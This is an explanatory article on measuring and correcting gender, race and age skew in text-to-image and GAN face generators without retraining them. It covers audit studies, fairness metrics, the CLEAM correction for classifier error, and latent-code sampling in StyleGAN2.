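# Correcting skewed output from pretrained image generators without retraining them

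## Where the skew comes from and what can be changed without retraining

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned images, many of them from the web, and it can then produce any number of different pictures for the same prompt. Some groups of people appear in these pictures far more often than others, and prompts for some jobs and scenes tend to produce the same kinds of people. One remedy is to retrain the generator on better-balanced images. Other methods, which take less computation, keep the pretrained generator's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and change only its random input, its prompt or the steps by which it forms an image.

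In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran the prompt "a human being, photorealistic" 400 times through each of two commercial generators and used face-analysis software to label the results. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2% of its images, compared with 13.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. When "someone" replaced "a human being", the share of men from GPT Image 1.5 fell to 27.5%. The Gemini model produced mostly women with all four wordings tested. The two generators hardly differed on race, and the software classed 96.4% of all 3,200 images as white.

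A much larger study found the same skew in images of jobs and everyday scenes. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, and generated 200 images per prompt from each of five open models (models whose weights anyone can download). They dropped images that showed no recognisable man or woman, or showed both, which left about 2.29 million. Women made up about 3% of the images for a cluster of mowing prompts and 8% for car maintenance, against 88% for baby care and 96% for nursing jobs. Prompts that only put a person next to an object gave milder results, with shares of women bunched around 40%. Job prompts gave the most extreme results, so most earlier studies, which had used job prompts, measured the skew where it is strongest.

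The skew persists in newer models. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four releases of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, on 20 occupations. The share of men was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% in successive releases, and firefighters were male in 94 to 100% of images, depending on the release. Girrbach and colleagues also saw no noticeable advantage for the larger of their five models.

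In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) gave GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 prompts drawn from university course material. For prompts about individual programming, all 64 of GPT Image 2's single-person images showed men. For prompts about programming together, 52% of the people in its group scenes were men. So the network can generate women who program, but it hardly ever does when the image shows only one person. This is encouraging for methods that keep the weights fixed, because they can only bring out what the network has already learned.

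Skew also appears in pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for eight kinds of object, first plainly ("car, one product only, no people") and then for a particular group ("car for women"). A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, recorded colour, shape and similar features in 8,000 pictures. The team measured how far each group's features differed from those of the plain prompt, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. The plain objects were closest to the "middle-aged" (0.222) and "White" (0.234) versions, and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 images had the same value for some feature, such as rose gold for women's laptops. The evidence that plain objects resemble some groups' versions more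 than others is weaker than the evidence for this uniformity, because for one of the five models, Stable Diffusion XL, the distances range only from 0.190 to 0.250 and men are the closest group.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

The five models in the study by Girrbach and colleagues are all diffusion models, as is the Stable Diffusion family. A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, the developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

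xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number t grows, so the picture goes from slightly grainy at low t to almost pure noise at the highest t. The network receives the noisy picture xₜ and learns to predict the noise in it.

Generation works in reverse, starting with random noise. The program uses the network to estimate which part is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until an image remains. Gupta and Brown used 30 such steps. Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed version of the image and expands the result into pixels at the end.

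A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the text embedding, which the denoising network takes as input at every step. In Stable Diffusion the encoder is usually CLIP, which was trained to give matching captions and pictures similar lists of numbers. Some samplers add a little fresh noise during denoising. With those that don't, the starting noise, the prompt and the settings determine the picture, so pictures made with the same prompt and settings differ only because their starting noise differs.

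Left like this, the images tend to follow the prompt rather loosely. The standard cure is classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the denoising network twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅, and combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Here ε(xₜ, ∅) is the noise the network predicts without a prompt, which leads towards some plausible image. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale w multiplies that difference. The sampler uses the result, ε̂, as its prediction. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Users normally set w well above 1. At w = 7.5, the setting of Gupta and Brown, each step takes 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction without it.

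The bracketed term contains everything the network associates with the prompt. For "firefighter", that includes the helmet, the hose and quite possibly a male face, and w multiplies them all.

In an older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Once trained, the generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image in a single pass, without repeated denoising.

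### Sources of the skew

The skew probably comes from the training images, since a network that learns from captioned photographs of mechanics will mostly produce men if most of those photographs show men. It is hard to say how much of the skew this explains, because models also amplify it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines *amplification* as a shift in the generator's proportions away from those in its training data. Most audits can't test for amplification because they compare the output with the workforce instead of the training data. For example, women hold 48% of US science jobs but appear in 1 to 18% of the scientist images that Gupta and Brown generated. This gap doesn't establish amplification, because web photographs of scientists may already show a far higher share of men than the profession has.

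Developers also filter the images before training and tune the models afterwards towards pictures that users like. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, treat both as likely influences on how generated faces look. They add that data, filtering, tuning and architecture all change at once between releases, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

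The text encoder contributes too. *LightFair* (2025), which presents a correction method for Stable Diffusion, found that the embedding of "CEO" was closer to the average embedding of male images, and that of "nurse" closer to the female average. Across 80 occupations, with 500 images generated for each, a larger difference between these distances correlated with a larger gender imbalance in the images. In a smaller test with six occupations, the imbalance was larger in the finished images than in the text embeddings, which suggests that the denoising network magnifies it. CLIP was both the measuring tool and the component being tested for skew, so the size of the magnification deserves more caution than the correlation with the counted gender shares.

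Sampling is the third source of skew. Guidance strengthens the prompt's associations, so raising the guidance scale can by itself increase the majority group's share. The starting noise is also random, so a small set of ten or twenty images can come out lopsided by chance even if the generator is balanced.

Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these sources contributes to the skew in a commercial service. Balestri treated both generators in that audit as black boxes and assumed nothing about their data or tuning beyond what the public documentation states.

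### Bias needs a target

"Biased" means nothing numerical until someone says what the output ought to look like. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the definition as a subtraction:

Bias(a | y) = Q(a | y) − T(a | y)

Q is the group share, the fraction of images for prompt y that show group a. T is that group's share in the target distribution, which someone has to choose. The result is positive when the group appears too often, negative when it appears too rarely, and zero when its share matches the target.

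Whether a generator shows too few or too many women as pilots depends on the target. In the audit by Gupta and Brown, women made up 12 to 20% of the pilots generated by the three older Stable Diffusion releases. That is 30 to 38 percentage points below an even split, but 3 to 11 points above the share in the US workforce, where 9% of pilots are women.

Measured skew also depends on which population the images are compared with. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators with US census figures, using prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo departed furthest from the census, partly because it produced so many people whom the classifier labelled Asian. The team points out that a global benchmark would contain far more Asian people than the American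 one. They call the choice of benchmark a normative question and don't say which is right. They give the example of US lawyers, 5% of whom are Black. A school might want pictures that match this figure or pictures that aren't limited by it.

A group's share of the images also doesn't measure how the group is portrayed. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* separates representation bias, where the output over-represents some groups, from stereotyping bias, where it ties a group to roles, settings, clothing or posture that were not in the prompt. Most research has dealt with representation bias. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by classifying the people in the images and reporting how even the proportions were.

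A generator can pass that test and still depict some groups less favourably than others. Alvero and colleagues named the group in every prompt, using 14 racial, ethnic and national categories across 27 generators, so the shares were equal by design. They then scored the faces with three automated measures of attractiveness, which reflect the tastes of the people whose ratings trained them. Faces from "Nigerian" prompts scored lowest on all three. The measures themselves favour white faces to some extent. On one of them, photographs of real white people scored 0.23 standard deviations above photographs of real Black people. The gap on that measure was 0.61 among the generated faces, and the measure's bias can't account for the difference.

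Mucher and colleagues found another form of unequal depiction. In all three of their generators, images classified as Black resembled one another more closely than images of other groups did. Producing more such images would bring the group shares closer to a target but would not make the images more varied.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Retraining could in principle deal with all of this, but people have three practical reasons to avoid it. First, fine-tuning a whole diffusion model for fairness takes a lot of computation, because corrections have to be sent back through the long chain of denoising steps. Second, users of a commercial service have neither its weights nor its training images. Third, *LightFair* warns that tuning a large number of parameters can overcorrect and lower the quality of the pictures. Applying a correction during generation also lets people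 change the target distribution later, which is useful because they disagree about what it should be.

A diffusion model offers four places to intervene.

1. The starting noise. One can try many noise samples and keep those that lead to under-represented groups, or adjust the noise before denoising begins. In a GAN the latent code takes this role.
2. The prompt. Adding "female" or "elderly" to some of the requests requires no access to the network, so outsiders can do it with almost any service. Wording that doesn't mention gender has an effect too. In 134 Midjourney images for *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated scenes, men appeared in 82.1% when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead.
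3. The text embedding. Once the encoder has produced its list of numbers, a program can shift that list, for instance along the direction that separates "male" from "female", before the denoising network reads it.
4. The denoising steps. An extra term at each step can push the half-formed image towards a chosen attribute, or away from the other images in the set.

Changing anything other than the prompt normally requires a model that runs on the user's own machine or a service that exposes the model's internals. This is one reason so much of the research uses Stable Diffusion.

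It is not always clear which methods count as "without retraining". *LightFair* leaves the large denoising network untouched but fine-tunes the text encoder using LoRA, a technique that trains small additional matrices instead of the full set of weights. The training moves the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "doctor" until it is equally far from the average male image and the average female image. During generation, the original encoder handles the early steps, which settle the coarse layout, and the corrected encoder handles the later ones, so that picture quality suffers less. *LightFair* reports a quarter of the training burden of earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but this is still training, and the encoder is part of the generator. Kim and colleagues likewise classify methods that update text embeddings or single layers as train-time methods, together with full fine-tuning.

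Whether small add-on networks count as avoiding retraining is less clear-cut. In classifier guidance, an older method related to the formula above, a separate classifier is trained to recognise an attribute in noisy, half-finished images, and the sampler uses its output to push each step towards that attribute. The generator's weights don't change, so the method counts as one that leaves the pretrained network alone. But it still requires labelled images and a training run, and any bias in the classifier carries over into the generated images. For someone who has the generator's weights but no labelled data or training budget, it is about as impractical as retraining.

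## Counting groups in generated images and correcting the count

Audits of image generators run to thousands of pictures, so researchers seldom count men and women by eye. They use an attribute classifier, a network that looks at a face and assigns it to a group. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, followed the usual procedure with eight publicly available models, four Western and four Chinese:

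1. They fixed the prompt, "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and wrote six more versions that named an emotion, such as "happy" or "fearful".
2. They generated 1,000 images for each prompt with each model, 56,000 in all.
3. A face detector searched every image. Where it found no face, they threw the image away and generated another.
4. A classifier labelled each face by gender, race and age.
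5. They divided the number of faces with each label by the total, which gives the group shares.
6. They compared the shares for the neutral prompt with global census data, which served as the target distribution.

Their classifier was FairFace, a network that learned to label race, gender and age from photographs of faces. DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, is a software library for the same job. CLIP can do this without training on labelled faces, because it gives matching captions and pictures similar lists of numbers. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a program compares the picture with sentences such as "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male" and picks the closest one. Of the 36 studies that Wan and colleagues surveyed, eight labelled people with CLIP and three with FairFace. Others used a vision-language model, although one, BLIP-2, failed on complicated pictures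 such as those with several people.

### From shares to a single number

To say how far a generator is from its target, researchers reduce the list of shares to one figure. The fairness discrepancy (FD), which Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, use, is the straight-line distance between the measured shares and the target:

FD = √( Σₐ [Q(a) − T(a)]² )

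As before, Q(a) is group a's measured share and T(a) is its target share. Suppose 90% of a generator's images show men and 10% show women, and the target is 50% each. Each share is off by 0.4, so FD = √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

Yamani and Baslyman (2024) list the Kullback–Leibler divergence among their measures. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each share and its target:

D = Σₐ Q(a) · ln[Q(a) / T(a)]

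For the same generator, D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

Entropy, H = −Σₐ Q(a) · ln Q(a), can be computed without a target. It is highest when all groups are equally common. For two groups, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of about 0.33. The shortfall from the maximum is 0.37, which equals the divergence from an even target. Entropy and divergence are therefore equivalent when the target is even, but entropy is the wrong measure for any other target. Some researchers also compute entropy within each picture to see whether a scene with several people includes different groups.

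Percentage improvements are not comparable across these measures. If a correction method moves the generator from 90/10 to 60/40, FD falls by 75%, from 0.57 to 0.14, while the divergence falls by about 95%, from 0.37 to 0.02. The worst possible FD against an even target also rises with the number of groups, from 0.71 with two to 0.87 with four. FD doesn't show which group is over-represented, since 90% women and 90% men would both score 0.57.

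Pooling images across occupations can completely hide a skew. A generator that draws only male firefighters and only female nurses can have an even split overall and an FD of zero, even though each occupation scores the maximum on its own. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026), which presents a method for steering diffusion models, therefore computes FD for each occupation and averages the results.

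In those occupation tests they also followed an earlier protocol that averages the classifier's confidence instead of counting labels, which can change the result a lot. If the classifier labels every face male but is only 70% confident each time, counting labels gives 100% men and an FD of 0.71, while averaging confidence gives 70% men and an FD of 0.28. An FD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

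### How many images are enough

The error that chance introduces shrinks as the number of images grows. If the true share of men is p and someone generates n independent images from the same prompt, the measured share will lie within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

Near an even split, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points with 100 images, 4.9 with 400, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Gupta and Brown had a margin of 9.8 points for each combination of occupation and model. In 16 of their 80 combinations, the measured share was less than 9.8 points from 50%, and they marked these results as only indicative.

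Counting small groups reliably requires larger samples. Young Black women made up on average 1.3% of the faces that Wei and colleagues generated. At that rate, more than a quarter of sets of 100 images would contain none. An audit with 100 images per prompt can be useful for counting men and women but is of very little use for counting combinations of gender, race and age.

FD cannot be negative, so chance deviations in either direction raise it. A perfectly balanced two-group generator has an average FD of about 0.06 with 100 images and about 0.03 with 400. An FD of 0.05 from 100 images may therefore come from a balanced generator.

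### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Generating more images reduces sampling error but not classifier error. Teo and colleagues showed that even a highly accurate classifier can give an inaccurate estimate of a group's share, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. They proposed a correction called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement).

Let p be the true share of men. Let u be the probability that the classifier labels a man as a man, and v the probability that it labels a woman as a woman. Each image then falls into one of four cases:

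- a man labelled as a man, with probability p·u
- a man labelled as a woman, with probability p·(1 − u)
- a woman labelled as a woman, with probability (1 − p)·v
- a woman labelled as a man, with probability (1 − p)·(1 − v)

The images counted as men are the correctly labelled men plus the mislabelled women. The expected count, as a share m of all images, is therefore

m = p·u + (1 − p)·(1 − v)

If a generator produces equal numbers of men and women, and a classifier correctly labels 98% of the men and 85% of the women, the classifier will label 0.5 · 0.98 + 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.565, or 56.5%, of the images as male. The count is skewed because the classifier mislabels 15% of the women but only 2% of the men.

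Collecting the terms in p gives m = p·(u + v − 1) + (1 − v), and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − (1 − v)) / (u + v − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.565 − 0.15) / 0.83 = 0.5, the true share. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Teo and colleagues classify 30 batches of 400 images and average the 30 counted shares. They then apply the formula to the average and to both ends of its 95% interval, which gives an estimate and an interval for the true share. Dividing by u + v − 1 widens the interval by about a fifth in the example and by much more for a poor classifier. The formula fails for a classifier that only guesses, because u + v = 1 and the divisor is zero.

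The interval accounts for chance in the sampling but treats u and v as exactly known, so it understates the uncertainty. If the classifier in the example were right about 88% of women instead of 85%, the corrected share would be 51.7%. The method also assumes that the generator shows at least some of each group. When almost all the output is male, the formula can return impossible values. In the example, it would correct a count of 99% men to 101%.

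Teo and colleagues needed generated images with known group shares to test the correction, so they paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They also sampled real photographs in known proportions to stand in for a generator with a chosen skew. The table gives some of the results, with separate accuracies for people who have the attribute and people who don't.

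| Images | Attribute | Classifier | Accuracy | True share | Counted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | female | ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | female | VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleGAN2 | black hair | ResNet-34 | 83.4% / 91.6% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 64.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | female | CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
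| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | female | CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| Real photographs | black hair | ResNet-18 | 88.1% / 88.7% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 89.9% |

Teo and colleagues express the error as a percentage of the true share. For gender in StyleGAN2's faces, correction reduced the average error over four classifiers from 8.68% to 0.90%. For Stable Diffusion, it reduced the average over four neutral wordings of the prompt from 5.75% to 0.44%. Most of the mistakes move the count towards an even split, so an uncorrected audit usually makes a skewed generator look fairer than it is. When Teo and colleagues sorted real photographs by whether the person looked young, which classifiers find hard, a group that made up 90% of the photographs was counted as 69%.

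The correction helps little when a generator is balanced and the classifier errs equally often on both groups, because the errors cancel. With real photographs split evenly by hair colour, the plain count gave 50.0% and the corrected count gave 50.4%.

The intervals around the Stable Diffusion results are less reliable than the estimates. Thirty batches of 400 make 12,000 draws from about 2,000 labelled pictures, so the same pictures appear repeatedly. The intervals describe that collection well, but they are too narrow to describe what Stable Diffusion would generate next.

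### Do the errors overturn earlier results?

Teo and colleagues argue that classifier error casts doubt on published improvements in fairness. The smallest error in their GAN tests was 4.98%, while the reported gains of two methods over an older one were 0.32% and 0.75%. The smaller gain came from an earlier method of their own, which had lowered FD from 0.107 to 0.105. That gain is negligible even with a perfect classifier, because detecting it by counting would take nearly a million images from each method.

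The argument is weaker for larger gains. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, scores two generators, its mistakes shift both counts in the same direction and shrink the gap between them to u + v − 1 times its true size. Teo and colleagues' own re-measurement supports this. They trained one GAN normally and another with importance weighting, which gives underrepresented examples more influence in training. With weighting, the majority gender's share fell from 72.7% to 68.0% by the plain count, and from 73.8% to 69.0% after correction. The correction made both generators look more skewed but left the improvement almost unchanged, and the corrected intervals didn't overlap.

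Correcting the count matters most for methods whose output is already close to an even split, because classifier error can reverse their ranking. The classifier in the worked example reports an even split when the true share of men is about 42%. A generator with 42% men would therefore get an FD of nearly zero, while a truly balanced one would get 0.09 and appear less fair.

### How well classifiers read generated faces

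CLEAM needs the classifier's accuracy for each group in generated images, but these have no labels, so researchers measure it on labelled photographs instead. Teo and colleagues used their hand-labelled faces to check whether the two accuracies match. ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in photographs, and 94.0% and 98.4% in StyleGAN2's images. This was a favourable test, because the GAN and the classifier had both learned from the same kind of celebrity portrait. The gender of a firefighter in a helmet and smoke may be much harder to classify.

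Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested three classifiers on images from two newer diffusion models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They asked for groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women", and kept the images in which a detector found the right number of faces. This left 1,832 faces with known labels. FairFace was right about gender for 99.7% of them and about race for 95.7%, and CLIP for 99.9% and 95.3%. DeepFace was less accurate, at 92.7% and 87.7%. The three classifiers agreed closely, scoring 0.94 for both race and gender on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

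These figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat. Each image's label comes from its prompt, and a generator told to draw a Black woman is likely to draw one who is easy to recognise as such. Faces from neutral prompts may be more ambiguous. Wei and colleagues checked FairFace in much the same way, so their results have the same weakness. Using 100 images for each combination of gender, race and age, they found that gender labels were nearly perfect and that most age errors were between neighbouring age groups.

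Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace, so its lower accuracy matters for their results. One of them checked 50 of their 8,100 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 86% and 99%, a weakness they acknowledge. Their main finding still holds. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people male. To reach that figure on a balanced set, it would have had to label more than half of the women as men. If all of its gender errors in the test by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön had been women taken for men, it would have labelled about 57% of a balanced set male.

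Counts by race are harder to correct than counts by gender. With three or more groups, the single formula becomes a system of equations, with an error rate for each way of mistaking one group for another, and each rate has to be estimated from labelled faces. d'Audiffret and colleagues applied CLEAM to gender and eyeglasses on a model of celebrity faces but left race uncorrected because the photographs have no race labels. Their table includes both corrected and uncorrected FDs, and the uncorrected FDs for race are less certain.

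### What people can and cannot add

Classifiers learn from human labels, and Teo and colleagues needed such labels to show that the counts were wrong. People also handle crowded scenes and odd poses better than classifiers do. But human labeling is expensive, and Yamani and Baslyman add that the annotators have to be a large and representative group. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, automated scores correlated highly with human ones for three of the four things they measured, which suggests that people are most useful for checking a sample and for judging whatever the software handles badly.

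Alvero and colleagues, for example, asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of 1,374 of their images, most of them generated, and compared the ratings with their three automated measures. The correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.48, so one measure fell below the 0.50 they had set beforehand as the minimum for validity. Automated scores of this kind deserve much less trust than automated gender labels.

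Adding annotators doesn't help when the categories are unclear. Wei and colleagues began with five race categories, but FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the others. The 19 people they asked recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89 to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues merged those three into "Others". The merged count is more reliable, but it would not change if a generator replaced every Indian face with a Latino one.

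### What no correction repairs

CLEAM makes the count agree with what human annotators would have said, but it doesn't check whether they were given sensible categories. Only six of the 36 studies surveyed by Wan and colleagues looked beyond two genders, and a classifier with two outputs will put everyone into one of them. Race classifiers also force each face into one of the available categories. For celebrity faces, d'Audiffret and colleagues restricted FairFace to "White" and "Black", so an Asian face had to count as one or the other.

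A poor choice of categories can also make the target absurd. The protocol for the occupation tests divides age into 0–19, 20–59 and 60 or over, and sets equal shares as the target. An FD of zero on "doctor" would require a third of the generated doctors to look younger than 20.

The classifier's labels also describe only appearance, since a generated face belongs to nobody and has no gender identity to get right. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a record of how a model depicts gender, and call faces "male-coded" or "female-coded". That use is defensible, but it is less defensible to infer from such counts how well a generator represents transgender people, because current classifiers represent them poorly, as noted in one of the studies in Wan and colleagues' survey. That study avoided gender labels by detecting things like trousers and comparing how often they appeared when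 the prompt named a gender and when it didn't.

The software can't read some faces. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, the detector rejected the most images for "fearful", because several models drew people covering their faces with their hands. It also filtered out cartoons, so the final shares describe only realistic, clearly visible faces. CLEAM can't correct for people who never reached the classifier, but an auditor can report the range of possible shares. If 200 of 1,000 images have no readable face and 80% of the rest show men, the true share of men is between 64% and 84%. This range is often wider than the sampling error and the classifier error together.

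The last problem arises when someone uses one encoder both to steer the generator and to score the result. Suppose the encoder associates long hair with women. Steering by it can produce men with long hair, and the same encoder will then count them as women, so the steering will seem to have worked. CLEAM can't correct this count because it uses error rates from ordinary photographs, and the encoder errs more often on the steered images. d'Audiffret and colleagues steer with one image-text encoder, SigLIP 2, and count with other classifiers, including FairFace. This removes the most direct form of the problem, but networks trained on similar photographs may still associate the same features with women, so a sample labelled by people remains the best safeguard.

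## Choosing balanced inputs for a face generator: StyleGAN2

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, argued early on for correcting a generator by changing the mix of latent codes it receives, rather than retraining its weights on better-balanced photographs. They worked with StyleGAN2, a GAN that takes no prompt and generates only faces, trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. Pal, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Harmony*, say that diffusion models produce better images and are more stable to train.

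StyleGAN2 starts from 512 random numbers. A small network inside the generator converts them into a second list of 512, and the remaining layers draw the face from that list. Tan and colleagues edit the second list because Shen, Yang and colleagues found in *InterFaceGAN* (2020) that a flat boundary separates faces by attributes such as gender and age much better there than in the first list. Below, "latent code" means the second list.

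### How latent distribution shifting works

Tan and colleagues call their method latent distribution shifting. Suppose the target is equal numbers of faces with and without eyeglasses.

1. Find the boundary. Generate 50,000 faces, score each for eyeglasses with a classifier, and keep the codes of the top 2% and the bottom 2%. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two sets of points, finds the flat boundary between them.
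2. Move the codes. Draw 2,500 new codes for each group. Slide each one straight to the boundary and then a fixed distance past it, into the wanted group's side.
3. Filter. Generate the faces and discard every code whose face the classifier puts in the wrong group.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to each group's remaining codes. The mixture describes them as ten overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a program can draw any number of new codes from it.
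5. Draw equally many codes from each group's mixture and generate the images.

The edit in step 2 is

z′ = z − (n · z) n + α n

Here z is the code and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The product n · z is the code's distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Subtracting (n · z) n puts the code on the boundary, and adding α n then moves it α units away.

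Suppose each code has two numbers instead of 512, and the boundary is the vertical axis, with men to the right and women to the left, so that n = (1, 0). The code (1.2, 0.5) produces a man's face. Its distance from the boundary is 1.2, so the subtraction moves it to (0, 0.5). With α = −2, it ends at (−2, 0.5), well inside the women's side. The second number, which stands for everything else about the face, stays at 0.5. Tan and colleagues used a distance of 3. To set several attributes at once, they added together one such edit for each attribute.

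### Balancing one attribute and preserving the rest

Tan and colleagues score the result with a formula that has two parts:

f = D(target attributes, even shares) + β · D(other attributes after correction, other attributes before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part is zero when the groups are equally common. The second part compares the other attributes within each group, for example how many of the people with eyeglasses are smiling, and is zero when the correction has not changed them. Tan and colleagues set β to 0.1, so changes to the other attributes count a tenth as much as an imbalance in the target. They call f the "fairness discrepancy", but it is different from the straight-line distance FD.

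Even with a perfect score, the overall share of another attribute can change. In *FairStyle*, Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022) classified 1,000 StyleGAN2 faces and found 15% men with eyeglasses, 5% women with eyeglasses, 27% men without and 53% women without. Men made up three quarters of the people with eyeglasses and about a third of those without. A sampler that puts eyeglasses on half the faces and preserves both proportions raises the overall share of men from 42% to 54%. Anyone who also wants an even gender split has to make gender a second target, which gives four groups of 25% each.

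None of the five steps minimises f directly. Drawing equally from the mixtures handles the first part of f, and the second part depends on the edit not changing other attributes.

### The results

Tan and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each test. The table gives some of their divergences from even shares.

| Attributes | Training photographs | Unmodified StyleGAN2 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
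| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 0.0006 |
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 0.0003 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.2994 | 0.4079 | 0.0079 |
| Black and gender | 0.5762 | 0.6075 | 0.0102 |
| Age, eyeglasses and gender | 0.3690 | 0.4771 | 0.0170 |
| Black, age and gender | 0.6694 | 0.7260 | 0.0159 |

A divergence of 0.603 between two groups means that about 1.8% of the faces were classed as Black. At 0.0003, the share is within about 1.3 percentage points of half. The corrected scores should include the second part of f, but probably not all of them do. The corrected score for smiling is exactly 0, and if it included that part, every other attribute would have to match its old proportions exactly in a finite sample. The scores are therefore good evidence of balance but weak evidence that the other attributes kept their old proportions.

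Tan and colleagues also tested the method with one step left out at a time. Without the edit, filtering random codes and fitting mixtures to them still reduced the divergence for age and eyeglasses from 0.4079 to 0.0497, and adding the edit reduced it to 0.0079. For Black and gender, leaving out the filter left a higher divergence (0.0404) than leaving out the edit (0.0292). Most of the balance comes from sorting codes into groups and drawing equally from each, and the edit mainly makes rare groups easier to collect. If half of StyleGAN2's Black faces are women, finding 2,500 Black women among random codes would require generating nearly 280,000 images.

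The unmodified generator scored worse than its training photographs on every attribute, so Tan and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify skew. The share of Black faces, for example, fell from about 2.5% in the photographs to 1.8% in the generated images. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that a close relative, StyleGAN2-ADA, preserves the racial shares of its training data. Their annotators found 4% Black faces both in FFHQ and in the generated images, but with samples of 1,000 they could easily have missed a fall of 0.7 points. For eyeglasses, the classifiers that Karakas and colleagues used gave a divergence of 0.186 in the photographs and 0.180 in the generated faces, so the amplification that Tan and colleagues found for that attribute may come from their classifier.

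### What the method assumes

#### A reliable classifier

Tan and colleagues steer and score with the same classifiers, which they acknowledge may be biased but assume are good enough. Karakas and colleagues scored the published mixtures with their own classifiers, which provides a partial check. They measured 0.0330 for age and eyeglasses, four times the original figure but still far below their 0.3836 for the unmodified generator. For age alone they measured 0.0018, which corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47 instead of almost exactly even.

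Classifiers can disagree by much more than this. Karakas and colleagues counted 42% men in StyleGAN2's output. *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used a different classifier on 5,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 also trained on FFHQ, and found 2.6 men for every woman. Their sampling settings may have differed too, but a correction that relied on one of these classifiers would look badly skewed when measured with the other.

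#### Flat boundaries

The edit works only if a flat boundary separates the groups. Shen and colleagues tested this on Progressive GAN, an older face generator without the second list of numbers. The boundaries correctly sorted more than 95% of the clear cases and at least 75% of the full set, which includes ambiguous faces.

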